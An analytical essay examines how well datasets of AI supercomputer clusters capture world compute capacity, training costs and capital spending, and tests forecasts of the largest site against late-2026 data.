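Companies are probably underrepresented in the dataset, because governments are more open about their machines. The shift toward private ownership could therefore have been smaller than it looks, although the study concludes that it may have been even larger. Excluding the mixed group, the recorded private share rises from 40 to 84 percent. If the dataset covered public machines four times as well as private ones in both years, the true share would have risen from about 73 to 96 percent. Companies would own even more of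 the total than the study found, but their share would have grown by 23 percentage points instead of 44.

In this example, the ratio of private to public capacity grows eightfold in both the sample and the world. The study's estimate of that growth would be too low only if its coverage of companies had worsened relative to its coverage of governments. This is plausible, since companies have become more secretive, but the study has no separate 2019 coverage estimates for the two groups to test it.

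The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, because coverage of companies relative to governments would have had to improve about eightfold to account for all of it. The sectors' growth rates are less clear. On the dataset's page, Pilz and colleagues say that total private capacity grew 2.7× a year and total public capacity 1.8×. Over six years, those rates would raise the private share, excluding the mixed group, from 40 to about 88 percent instead of 84. The study gives nearly the same rates for the leading clusters in each sector, so Pilz and colleagues may have applied them to the totals by mistake.

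### Why the study avoids shares by company or chip

Pilz and colleagues did not analyze the shares of individual companies and chip types because coverage varies too much between them. For example, the dataset has 149,000 H100s at Meta and 8,000 at Google, a ratio of about 19 to 1. The two companies had reportedly acquired 350,000 and 170,000, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

An appendix lists the chips in the dataset, with a warning that they are probably not representative. NVIDIA's chips account for 86 percent of performance in the table, though the figure in the accompanying text is about 75 percent. The paper describes this as consistent with NVIDIA's market share of 70 to 95 percent, but almost any plausible result would fit such a wide range.

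Country shares also depend on which companies the researchers found. Most of Google's missing capacity is probably American, as are the five large sites in the June 2026 table. Adding the five sites' 300,000 H100e to the study's totals would raise the American lead over China from about 8 to 1 to more than 10 to 1. Errors in company coverage cancel out in national totals only if each country has a similar mix of open and secretive owners.

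### What happens when planned clusters count as real

The dataset also contains unbuilt clusters. Epoch AI marks them as "Planned" and recommends a filtered version of the dataset for analysis. Including the planned clusters can change the results drastically.

In 2025, the Texas data center company TRG Datacenters published *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking of countries based on 746 of the dataset's entries. It credits the United States with 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million and China with 0.4 million. The ten countries in its table total 79 million. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, says the ten countries "collectively operate" this capacity, and The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reported the ranking as news.

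At least four-fifths of the ranking's 79 million H100e could not have been operating when the ranking appeared. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's count of all AI chips sold worldwide had reached just over 15 million H100e by January 2026, several months later.

Several details show that planned clusters are the main cause:

- The filtered version of the dataset has 482 entries, according to Epoch AI, and the ranking uses 746.
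- The study counts 850,000 H100e in operating American clusters in March 2025. The ranking's American total is 47 times as large.
- The ranking gives the United Arab Emirates 188,000 chips. To provide 23.1 million H100e, each would need to be as fast as 123 H100s. For planned clusters, the dataset can have a performance estimate without a chip count, which would produce exactly this kind of mismatch.
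- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the operating capacity of the country's best-known AI project at zero on 18 November 2026, more than a year after the ranking.

The unfiltered data also contains possible duplicates and doubtful reports, which may have added to the error. But duplicate entries for existing clusters could not plausibly explain why more than 60 million H100s are missing.

For some planned clusters, the power is known but the chips don't exist yet, so Epoch AI projects performance by assuming that performance per watt will keep improving by 1.26× a year. A gigawatt planned for four years from now therefore counts for about 2.5 times as much computing as a gigawatt today. The ranking includes this future efficiency in a country's present capacity.

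Including planned clusters changes the order of countries as well as the total. China is a distant second in operating capacity but seventh in the ranking that includes planned clusters, with only half a percent of the total. The United Arab Emirates has 29 percent. This ranking mostly measures who has announced the biggest projects, and Chinese owners have good reason not to announce theirs.

### How much of the planned capacity will exist?

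Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified 377 proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts between 2021 and 2025. Uptime, which advises data center operators, expects half of such proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that about 25 percent of the planned power will be used.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assigns zero power to sites that are built but don't reach full power. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5 percent, assuming that large and small proposals do equally well.

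Progress has been slow. Of the projects announced between 2021 and 2024, Uptime Institute found that 12 percent had an early phase running and 37 percent were moving ahead but had no phase running yet. Another 48 percent were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and 3 percent had been canceled. Many of these sites are not for AI, so the proportions may differ for AI projects.

Abu Dhabi shows how large the gap can be for one project. The campus proposed there would have 5,000 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI expects its Stargate site to have 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100e in December 2026, and 1,000 megawatts and about 2 million H100e in early 2028. The latest satellite image behind that schedule is a year old, so the first buildings could open earlier or later. Even if they are already running, they have about 1 percent of the computing capacity that the 2025 ranking listed for the country.

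Multiplying all planned capacity by 25 percent would not fix the ranking, because it would leave every country's share of that capacity unchanged, although projects in some countries are much more likely to succeed than in others. It would reduce the 79 million H100e to about 20 million, but that would be an estimate for an unspecified future year. A researcher estimating present shares would need to exclude planned clusters, while estimating future shares requires a completion date and a probability of success for each project.

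### Correcting an uneven sample

Researchers can correct for some missing clusters by giving more weight to the groups the sample covers poorly. For example, to estimate how much computing power TPUs provide relative to H100s, they could take the 2025 dataset, where the ratio is 3 to 100, and divide each chip's recorded total by its coverage. With 4 million TPUs produced, 3.5 million H100s and H200s, and the same performance per chip as in the dataset, the ratio becomes 30 to 100, ten times the ratio in the raw data.

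Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample entirely, so researchers have to add it from outside estimates. Pilz and colleagues had no confirmed cluster of NVIDIA's H20 chips, although they estimate that a million were sold to China. At a seventh of an H100's peak performance, those chips would equal about 143,000 H100s, or a fifth of IDC's total for China in 2024.

Researchers can use chip sales to correct the balance between NVIDIA and Google, but sales figures give little information about where the chips went, so correcting the balance between countries requires national totals like IDC's. Weighting also assumes that the clusters researchers found resemble the ones they missed. If Meta announces its largest clusters but not its smaller ones, giving Meta more weight will exaggerate the number of large clusters.

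When there isn't enough information to correct a share, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest values it could have. If a dataset covers 15 percent of world capacity and 75 percent of that is American, the true American share must be between 11 percent, if everything missing is abroad, and 96 percent, if everything missing is American. With 46 percent coverage, the same recorded share would give a range of 35 to 89 percent. The width of the range equals the share of capacity that is missing, so finding more clusters narrows it even if coverage remains uneven. Ranges based on plausible coverage, like those in the table of national shares, are narrower but depend on the assumptions about coverage.

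### Testing how much one cluster matters

Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system can significantly change the overall distribution. A simple way to test this is to remove the systems one at a time and recalculate the distribution.

Without Colossus, the American share in March 2025 would fall from 75 to about 70 percent, and China's would rise from 15 to 18 percent. Without El Capitan, the public share would fall from 15 to about 12 percent. Neither omission would reverse a conclusion. China's peak in early 2022 depends more on a single system, OceanLight.

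Removing recorded clusters from the dataset shows whether a result depends on one machine, but not whether a whole group of machines is missing. For example, it would not have shown that the dataset lacked most of Google's TPUs.

### Comparing independent lists

The best way to find missing groups is to compare the sample with a list compiled by a different method. Epoch AI's satellite-based estimates revealed large Google sites that the 2025 study had almost certainly missed. The estimates would be more useful if they went back to 2019, when the trend begins.

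Cloud companies publish lists of their regions and the chips customers can rent in each. Researchers can use these lists as another check, by counting the countries where AI chips are available and looking for any that are missing from a cluster dataset. The count can't produce shares of capacity, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. It also leaves out hardware that companies keep for themselves.

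Comparing two lists can also give an estimate of how many clusters are missing from both. Suppose one list has 40 large clusters, another has 30, and 12 are on both. The second list then contains 30 percent of the clusters on the first. If the lists are independent, it should also contain about 30 percent of all large clusters, which means there are about 100. The two lists together have 58, so about 42 are missing from both.

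Lists of AI clusters are rarely independent, because a famous machine like Colossus appears on nearly all of them while a secret one may appear on none. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. Matching the lists is also difficult when one records clusters and the other records whole sites. The method works better if researchers apply it separately to groups such as government machines, American companies and Chinese companies, because clusters within each group are more equally likely to be found.

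## Do the largest clusters show what frontier training uses and costs?

Another way to study frontier hardware is to list the AI models trained with the most compute and identify the chips used to train them. This sample leaves out large clusters that never trained a leading model, but it can include hardware that no owner announced, since a paper about a model often describes the hardware used to train it. The best-known study of this kind found that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4× a year, faster than the 1.9× that Pilz and colleagues found for the hardware cost of leading clusters.

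### Selecting models instead of clusters

For *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable models. A model is notable if it advanced the state of the art on a benchmark, has at least 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or has similar historical importance. They kept the 276 that had an estimate of training compute and came out between October 2015 and December 2023. They then selected the 41 that ranked in the top ten by training compute on their release dates, excluding fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid double-counting costs.

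This is the top-10 rule from the cluster study, applied to models. Cottier and colleagues preferred it because its result depends only on whether the database contains the leading models. Percentile rules also depend on how many smaller models the researchers happened to collect.

They tested the rule in several ways. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models gave similar growth. Keeping the models furthest above the long-run compute trend gave slower growth, because that rule dropped many early models. Changing how quickly hardware loses value, or when training began, moved the costs by 4 to 30 percent on average but had no significant effect on the growth rate. The choice of cost measure mattered little too, but leaving out Google's chips made a clear difference:

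| Cost measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up by the run, plus electricity | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9 |
| Same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7 |
| Cloud rental price | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1 |
| Full purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0 |

TPUs have a large effect because the study assumes they are cheap. In Epoch AI's updated list of training costs, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used 1.6×10²⁵ operations and cost $8 million, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 used 1.8×10²⁵ operations and cost $20 million. Leaving out the TPUs also removes nearly half the sample, so part of the change may come from which models remain.

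The choice of which models to include can greatly change the estimated growth in training costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs grew about 3.1× a year across 124 notable systems published between 2009 and 2022. Across 25 "large-scale" systems, which came out from late 2015 and used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, costs grew about 1.6× a year, with a range of 1.3× to 2.5×.

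The large-scale trend was flatter mainly because the selection rule favored outliers, and some of the biggest came early. Two 2017 versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo were so expensive that later systems did not stand out by comparison. Summit had the same effect in the cluster data. The 2023 study acknowledged that such a large gap in growth rates could not last, because typical systems would soon have cost more than the largest ones.

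### Current training costs

In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5× a year, well above both earlier estimates for frontier models. Its other figures imply a similar rate. Training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI's page listing training costs still gives the older rate of 2.4× a year.

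The cost of the most expensive known training run has grown less smoothly. GPT-4 cost about $40 million in March 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B about $50 million in July 2024. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million. That is growth of about 1.2× a year from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1-405B, but 3.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. xAI also built Colossus, so one company's decisions strongly affect the recent records for both clusters and training runs.

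Samples of models also have gaps. An overview of Epoch AI's research from September 2026 or later still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Developers have very likely done larger runs since then but haven't published enough to estimate their compute. A newer model can also need less compute than an older one. OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to the company's pattern of using about 100 times as much compute for each generation. A trend based on models can therefore dip while developers' hardware keeps growing.

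### What one run costs

A developer can use its cluster again after a training run ends. Cottier and colleagues therefore charge each run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that chips lose value because newer ones offer more performance per dollar, which leaves a $10,000 chip worth about $7,240 after a year. For runs of a few months, they use an approximation:

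hardware cost of a run = value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.322

If a developer buys a cluster for $1 billion and immediately starts a 90-day run, the run uses up about 7.9 percent of the cluster's value, or $79 million, not counting electricity. A 126-day run on the same cluster would cost $111 million. A 90-day run started a year after the purchase would cost $58 million, because the hardware would be worth less by then.

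Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the training run cost $40 million. A competitor would need about $800 million up front to build a similar cluster, but $40 million is closer to what OpenAI gave up by using the hardware for GPT-4 instead of something else.

The share depends on how long the hardware is assumed to stay useful. The 2023 study spread the purchase price evenly over two years, which would put the cost of the 90-day run at $123 million. Applying either method to every model leaves the growth rate much the same.

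Cost estimates for individual models can be far off. Meta's training log for OPT-175B lists a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or about $2 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate $700,000 with their main method and $1.5 million with their method based on rental prices. They expect the main method to be accurate within a factor of three or four for most models trained on GPUs, and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs.

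### Why training costs grew faster than cluster costs

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why training costs grew 2.4× a year while cluster costs grew only 1.9×. One is that the largest training runs became 1.4× longer each year, so each run used up more of a cluster's life. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives 2.7, slightly more than 2.4. Cottier and colleagues use 1.2× a year for the growth in run length, which would give 2.3. Longer runs could therefore account for most or all of the difference.

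The other reason they give is the rising cost of research staff, but this can't be right, because the 2.4× covers only hardware and electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs separately, and for only four models. Staff costs, including the value of company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing those models. That proportion changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so there isn't much evidence that including staff costs would change the growth rate.

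Run length doesn't fully explain the difference either. It has no effect on purchase price, so if it were the whole explanation, the full purchase price of the hardware behind frontier models would have grown at close to the 1.9× a year for clusters (range 1.8 to 2.1). It grew 2.5× a year (range 2.1 to 3.0), and the two ranges hardly overlap.

The samples probably show different growth in cost because they cover different owners and years. For company clusters alone, growth in cost rises to 2.06×, because the large government machines of 2019 are excluded, and it reaches 2.39× in the 8-bit trend since July 2021. The gap shrinks as the cluster sample more closely matches the hardware that AI developers were buying.

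### How much of a leading cluster does a run need?

Pilz and colleagues also compared the two kinds of sample directly. For each of the largest known training runs, they calculated how powerful a cluster the developer would have needed:

performance needed = training compute / (duration in seconds × 0.40)

The 0.40 is the utilization they assumed. Where a developer had not published the training duration, they estimated it from the trend for other large models. They subtracted the duration from the model's publication date to approximate when training started. They considered only company clusters. For each one, they used the highest peak performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits, because the database of models counts operations regardless of precision.

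Between 2019 and 2025, the leading company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The performance needed grew 3.4× a year and cluster performance grew 3.0× a year, but the difference between these growth rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

The factor of ten depends on the assumed utilization. If developers reached 30 percent of peak speed, the runs needed more hardware, so the factor falls to 7.5. At 50 percent, it rises to 12.5.

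Numerical precision could matter more. An H100 that reaches 40 percent of its 16-bit peak reaches only 20 percent of its 8-bit peak, so the study's method understates the cluster needed for a 16-bit run on H100s by half. Correcting for this reduces the factor of ten to five. The V100s of 2019 had no fast 8-bit mode, so the early runs don't need this correction. If developers had trained at 16 bits throughout, the right comparison would be with the 16-bit performance of company clusters, which grew 2.7× a year. The gap between 2.7× and 3.4× is much larger than the one the study tested.

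Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a different sample, language models that ranked in the top five by training compute, and finds the opposite. It estimates that the computing power used for frontier runs grew about 2.4× a year, more slowly than the leading clusters did. So it isn't clear which has grown faster.

The p-value means that if both trends were the same, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time. That isn't strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the trends are equal. Assuming roughly normal errors and a two-sided test, the 90 percent range for the ratio of the two annual growth factors is about 0.97 to 1.32. Over six years, the performance needed could have grown slightly less than the clusters' performance or five times as much. Even at the central estimates of 3.4×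 and 3.0× a year, the factor of ten would shrink by roughly half over that time, for example from 15 to 7.

The largest clusters and the largest training runs often belonged to different companies, and the researchers had no matching cluster for about half of the 25 largest runs. The factor of ten therefore doesn't mean that developers trained on a tenth of their own clusters.

Grok 4 probably came much closer to using a whole leading cluster. Its training took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Completing them in 90 days at 40 percent utilization would require about 160,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 80,000 at 8-bit precision. Colossus had 200,000 chips, only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many. xAI may not have published everything needed to check this estimate, and a longer run would have needed fewer chips.

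### Who uses the largest sites?

The owner of a site that could train a very large model may instead use the chips to serve customers or run experiments, or rent them to other companies.

Colossus 1, for example, held the record for largest cluster in early 2025, when it was xAI's main training machine, but a competitor, Anthropic, now uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's table of record sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 next to every date, including September 2024, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had the world's largest cluster then.

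The leading developers also have far more computing capacity than any single site provides. Epoch AI estimated how much each of five was using in December 2025. The table below compares those figures with the largest site each used at the time:

| Developer | Capacity in use (H100e) | 90% range | Largest known site (H100e) | Site's share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 21% |
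| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Colossus 1 or 2, 280,000 each | 46% |

The shares use the middle estimates and assume that the developer was the site's only user, but Microsoft also uses Fairwater Atlanta. Meta's share may be too low, because Prometheus grew from 92,000 H100e in October to 410,000 by mid-January.

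A ranking by largest site would put Anthropic first and Google DeepMind fourth. By total capacity, DeepMind was second and may have been first. Google has spread its hardware over many medium-sized sites, so a sample of the largest sites understates its total capacity.

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to H100e by assuming that OpenAI's hardware matches the mix of chips NVIDIA was selling. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated 1.64 million H100e from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when they give about 380,000 and 510,000 H100e.

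OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in those two years, or roughly 4.1× a year. The record for the largest site grew 3.3× a year over a later but overlapping period. A forecaster who used the site record to estimate OpenAI's available computing would probably have underestimated its growth.

Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they own much more hardware than their AI laboratories use. Google has said about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

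The five developers used about 6.1 million H100e in total at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but owners had not yet installed all of them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used 51 percent. Growth in the world's stock of AI chips is a weak guide to growth at the leading laboratories, because they can also expand by taking a larger share of the stock.

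### Final training runs are a small part of the work

Even when a developer reserves chips for research, it uses them much of the time to test designs on smaller models, repeat failed runs and generate synthetic data, rather than for a model's final training run.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a middle value of 2.2. Their evidence came mostly from models published between 2020 and 2022. For GPT-4, including the extra compute raises the hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million.

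More recent evidence suggests a much higher ratio for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

The two ratios measure slightly different things. Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, while the OpenAI figure covers everything its researchers did in a year. Epoch AI included the final runs of models OpenAI published between April 2024 and March 2025, and priced them at cloud rates. The figure also covers only one company in one year. Still, if final runs took $500 million of the $6.8 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024, they accounted for only about 7 percent.

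A developer with a very large cluster can therefore keep it busy without ever using all of it for one model.

### Company capital spending

The largest technology companies spend far more than any one cluster costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that capital spending by the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud businesses and data centers) would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows about 70 percent a year, which implies roughly $410 billion in 2025.

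xAI's Colossus had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, equal to 1.7 percent of that year's total, which doesn't include xAI. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 700,000 H100e, at $35 billion, or 5 percent of the 2026 total. But Amazon spread the spending over more than one year, and the estimate is probably too high because Epoch AI priced Amazon's own chips like NVIDIA's.

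Capital spending also covers more than working AI chips. Axios notes that some of it pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity, and for maintaining existing systems. Companies pay for a site before it opens, but a cluster enters a dataset only once it is running, so a jump in spending can take a year or two to show up in the size of the largest sites.

The growth rates differ for good reasons:

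| What grew | Growth per year | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of leading clusters, 2019–March 2025 | 1.9× | The price of a machine at the frontier |
| Cost of frontier training runs, as of November 2026 | 3.5× | The price of one final training run |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7× | The money going into data centers overall |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | What one developer pays for research and customers |
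| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | The same, for a developer growing faster |

Total spending on sites and the cost of the largest site can grow at different rates, so one growth rate is not a substitute for the other. Suppose companies build ten sites for $10 billion each in one year. If they build twenty at the same price the next year, total spending doubles but the cost of the largest site doesn't change. If they instead build five for $20 billion each, the cost of the largest site doubles but total spending stays the same.

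Growth in total spending does agree well with growth in chip sales. If spending on chips grows 1.7× a year and the performance each dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, the computing power sold should grow about 2.5× a year, which is the rate Epoch AI finds for quarterly sales. The agreement is approximate because capital spending includes buildings and the performance figure adjusts for inflation.

The last two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Most of this money is rent paid to cloud companies for hardware they have already bought, so adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count much of the same hardware twice.

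The capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle doesn't cover the whole industry either. These five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their spending leaves out SpaceXAI, specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and nearly all Chinese owners. Because the five companies' share has been rising, their spending has probably grown somewhat faster than the industry's.

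## How well have forecasts from these samples held up?

Pilz and colleagues used their growth rates to forecast the largest AI supercomputer of each year to 2030. In late November 2026, the largest site had nearly 1.5 times the computing capacity those rates imply for that date, putting it about five months ahead of the forecast. The forecast was fairly accurate for one based on a single machine, though partly by luck.

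### From Colossus to 2030

Pilz and colleagues take Colossus as it was in March 2025 and multiply each of its figures by the fitted growth factor for every year that follows:

future value = value in March 2025 × growth factor^(years since March 2025)

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 2×10²⁰ | 2.5× | 5×10²⁰ | 3×10²¹ | 2×10²² |
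| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Total power | 300 MW | 2.0× | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $7 billion | 1.9× | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |

The paper calls its method simplistic and rounds the results heavily. Its forecasts are also consistent with counting growth in whole years, as if Colossus dated from June 2025 instead of March. Including the missing three months would raise the performance forecast for 2030 by about a quarter.

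The paper described the chips and the spending as achievable. It estimated that factories could make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so the projected two million would be 1 to 27 percent of one year's production. Buildings would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion of hardware. It described the power supply as more doubtful, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site needed even several gigawatts. It predicted that developers would spread training over several sites instead.

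Companies are now proposing campuses closer to that size. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) describes an Arizona project of up to 6 gigawatts, two-thirds of the 2030 forecast. The project is still a proposal, and the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote.

### Testing the forecast in late 2026

Over the 1.75 years from March 2025 to early December 2026, growth of 2.5× a year would multiply performance by 5.0, taking Colossus from 200,000 H100e to 1.0 million. The same calculation gives 1.0 gigawatt of total power and about $22 billion of hardware.

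Epoch AI's current figures for Colossus 2 are 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100e of computing capacity. Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2, updated on 27 November, lists the same computing capacity. The 946 megawatts in its 6 November ranking is an older estimate.

| | Forecast for December 2026 | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 1.0 million | 1.475 million | 0.82 million |
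| IT power | 0.9 GW | 1.25 GW | 1.04 GW |
| Total power | 1.0 GW | 1.5–1.7 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Computing equipment | $22 billion | $32 billion | $27 billion (probably too high) |

The forecast uses 16-bit performance and Epoch AI uses 8-bit. This makes almost no difference in H100e, because the main chips at both sites are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 is. In raw FLOP/s, the difference is large. Comparing Colossus 2's 8-bit peak of 2.9×10²¹ with the 16-bit forecast of 1.0×10²¹ would make the forecast look too low by a factor of three.

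The power forecast missed by more than a direct comparison suggests, because it covers total power, including cooling, while Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 covers only IT power. Compared directly, Colossus 2 appears 25 percent larger than forecast. Dividing the forecast by 1.10, the study's 2025 ratio of total to IT power, raises the difference to nearly 40 percent. Epoch AI assumes a higher ratio, about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners, which would put the total power of Colossus 2 at 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts.

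The cost forecast excludes construction, so comparing it with the full cost of Colossus 2 exaggerates the error. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the whole site cost about $47 billion, more than twice the forecast. The computing equipment alone comes to $32 billion, or 1.5 times the forecast. That estimate is calculated directly from the power figure, so counting chips gives a better check. If the new buildings have the same kind of chips as the old ones, the site holds the equivalent of about 580,000 B200s. At $37,000 each, the chips alone would cost nearly $22 billion, so the forecast was very likely too low.

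New Carlisle has less computing capacity than forecast but more power, because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt. In the table, its equipment cost is also above the forecast, but the true cost may well be below it because Amazon pays so little for its own chips.

How a site is defined could affect the comparison more than any of these conversions. Pilz and colleagues count one contiguous campus, while Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. If a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity belonged to a separate campus under Pilz and colleagues' rule, the remaining 1.1 million H100e would be close to the forecast.

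Published totals can cover more than one data center. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives 1.29 gigawatts and $48.7 billion for the Memphis campus in September. Those figures combine Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, though they are similar to the current figures for Colossus 2 alone.

Epoch AI's 80 percent error range for record holders puts Colossus 2 between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100e, so the forecast was probably too low under Epoch AI's definition of a site. The size of the error also depends on the week, since in early November Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million, only about 1.2 times the forecast for that date.

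The forecasts look less accurate when tested using the study's published figures for June 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI's database listed New Carlisle at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in May 2026, compared with the study's 600 megawatts and $14 billion. Much of the cost difference comes from including construction. Adding the missing three months raises the power forecast to about 710 megawatts, which explains a small part of the gap.

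### Starting from the record holder

A forecast that starts from a single machine carries forward that machine's deviation from the trend line. If the largest machine so far is twice the size the line predicts, every later forecast will also be twice the line's value. With growth of 2.5× a year, the forecast reaches each size about nine months before the trend line does.

The study's earlier record holders show how large this effect can be. Each row below applies the same growth factor, 2.5× a year, to a different starting machine:

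| Starting machine | Date | Size (16-bit H100e) | Forecast for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2019 | 3,492 | 3.4 million |
| Sunway OceanLight | June 2021 | 6,008 | 0.93 million |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 14,566 | 0.90 million |
| Meta's 2024 cluster | June 2024 | 24,576 | 0.24 million |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 | 1.0 million |

If Pilz and colleagues had made their forecast nine months earlier, starting from Meta's cluster, they would have predicted only a sixth of the capacity that Colossus 2 now has. If they had also known about Google's Papillion site, which had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, they would have predicted about 0.66 million H100e. Missing a large site can therefore make a forecast too low even when the growth rate is right.

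Colossus turned out to be a good starting point for forecasting the record. Epoch AI's later trend line for the largest site passes through about 180,000 H100e in early March 2025, only 10 percent below Colossus. But the study's growth rate is for the ten largest clusters, and the record may grow at a different rate.

The largest site grew 3.1× a year between March 2025 and November 2026. Pilz and colleagues note that using only company clusters would have given higher forecasts. Their 8-bit trend of 3.17× a year for those clusters gives 1.5 million H100e for December 2026, almost exactly the size of Colossus 2, but the same trend would have been about 25 percent too high in early November. One successful forecast isn't enough to choose between the trends.

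### How the choice compounds by 2030

Growth of 2.5× a year from Colossus's performance would give 2.4×10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits in June 2030, or about 25 million H100e. Growth of 3.3× a year would give 1.0×10²³ FLOP/s, or about 105 million H100e. The second growth factor is about a third larger than the first, which makes the forecast 4.3 times larger after five and a quarter years.

The higher forecast is hard to believe because of the power it would require. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of IT power. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a site in mid-2030 would have about 3,800 per megawatt. The lower forecast would then require 6 or 7 gigawatts of IT power and the higher one about 27 gigawatts, which is well over twice New York City's peak demand. Growth in the record for a single site will very likely fall below 3.3× a year before mid-2030, even if companies keep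 adding computing capacity elsewhere.

The range of growth rates from Epoch AI's simulations is even less useful this far ahead. The largest site would have 16 million H100e in 2030 if growth were 2.3× a year, and more than a billion if it were 5.1×.

### Forecasts for individual sites

Researchers can also forecast from construction schedules instead of extending a trend. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total power in 2026. The results below use its default ratios of total to IT power:

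| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | Total power, late November 2026 | Probably passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1.2 GW | March |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1.7 GW | Between April and August |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March, borderline | 0.8 GW | Not yet |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 0.8 GW | Not yet |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 1.0–1.2 GW | Around November |

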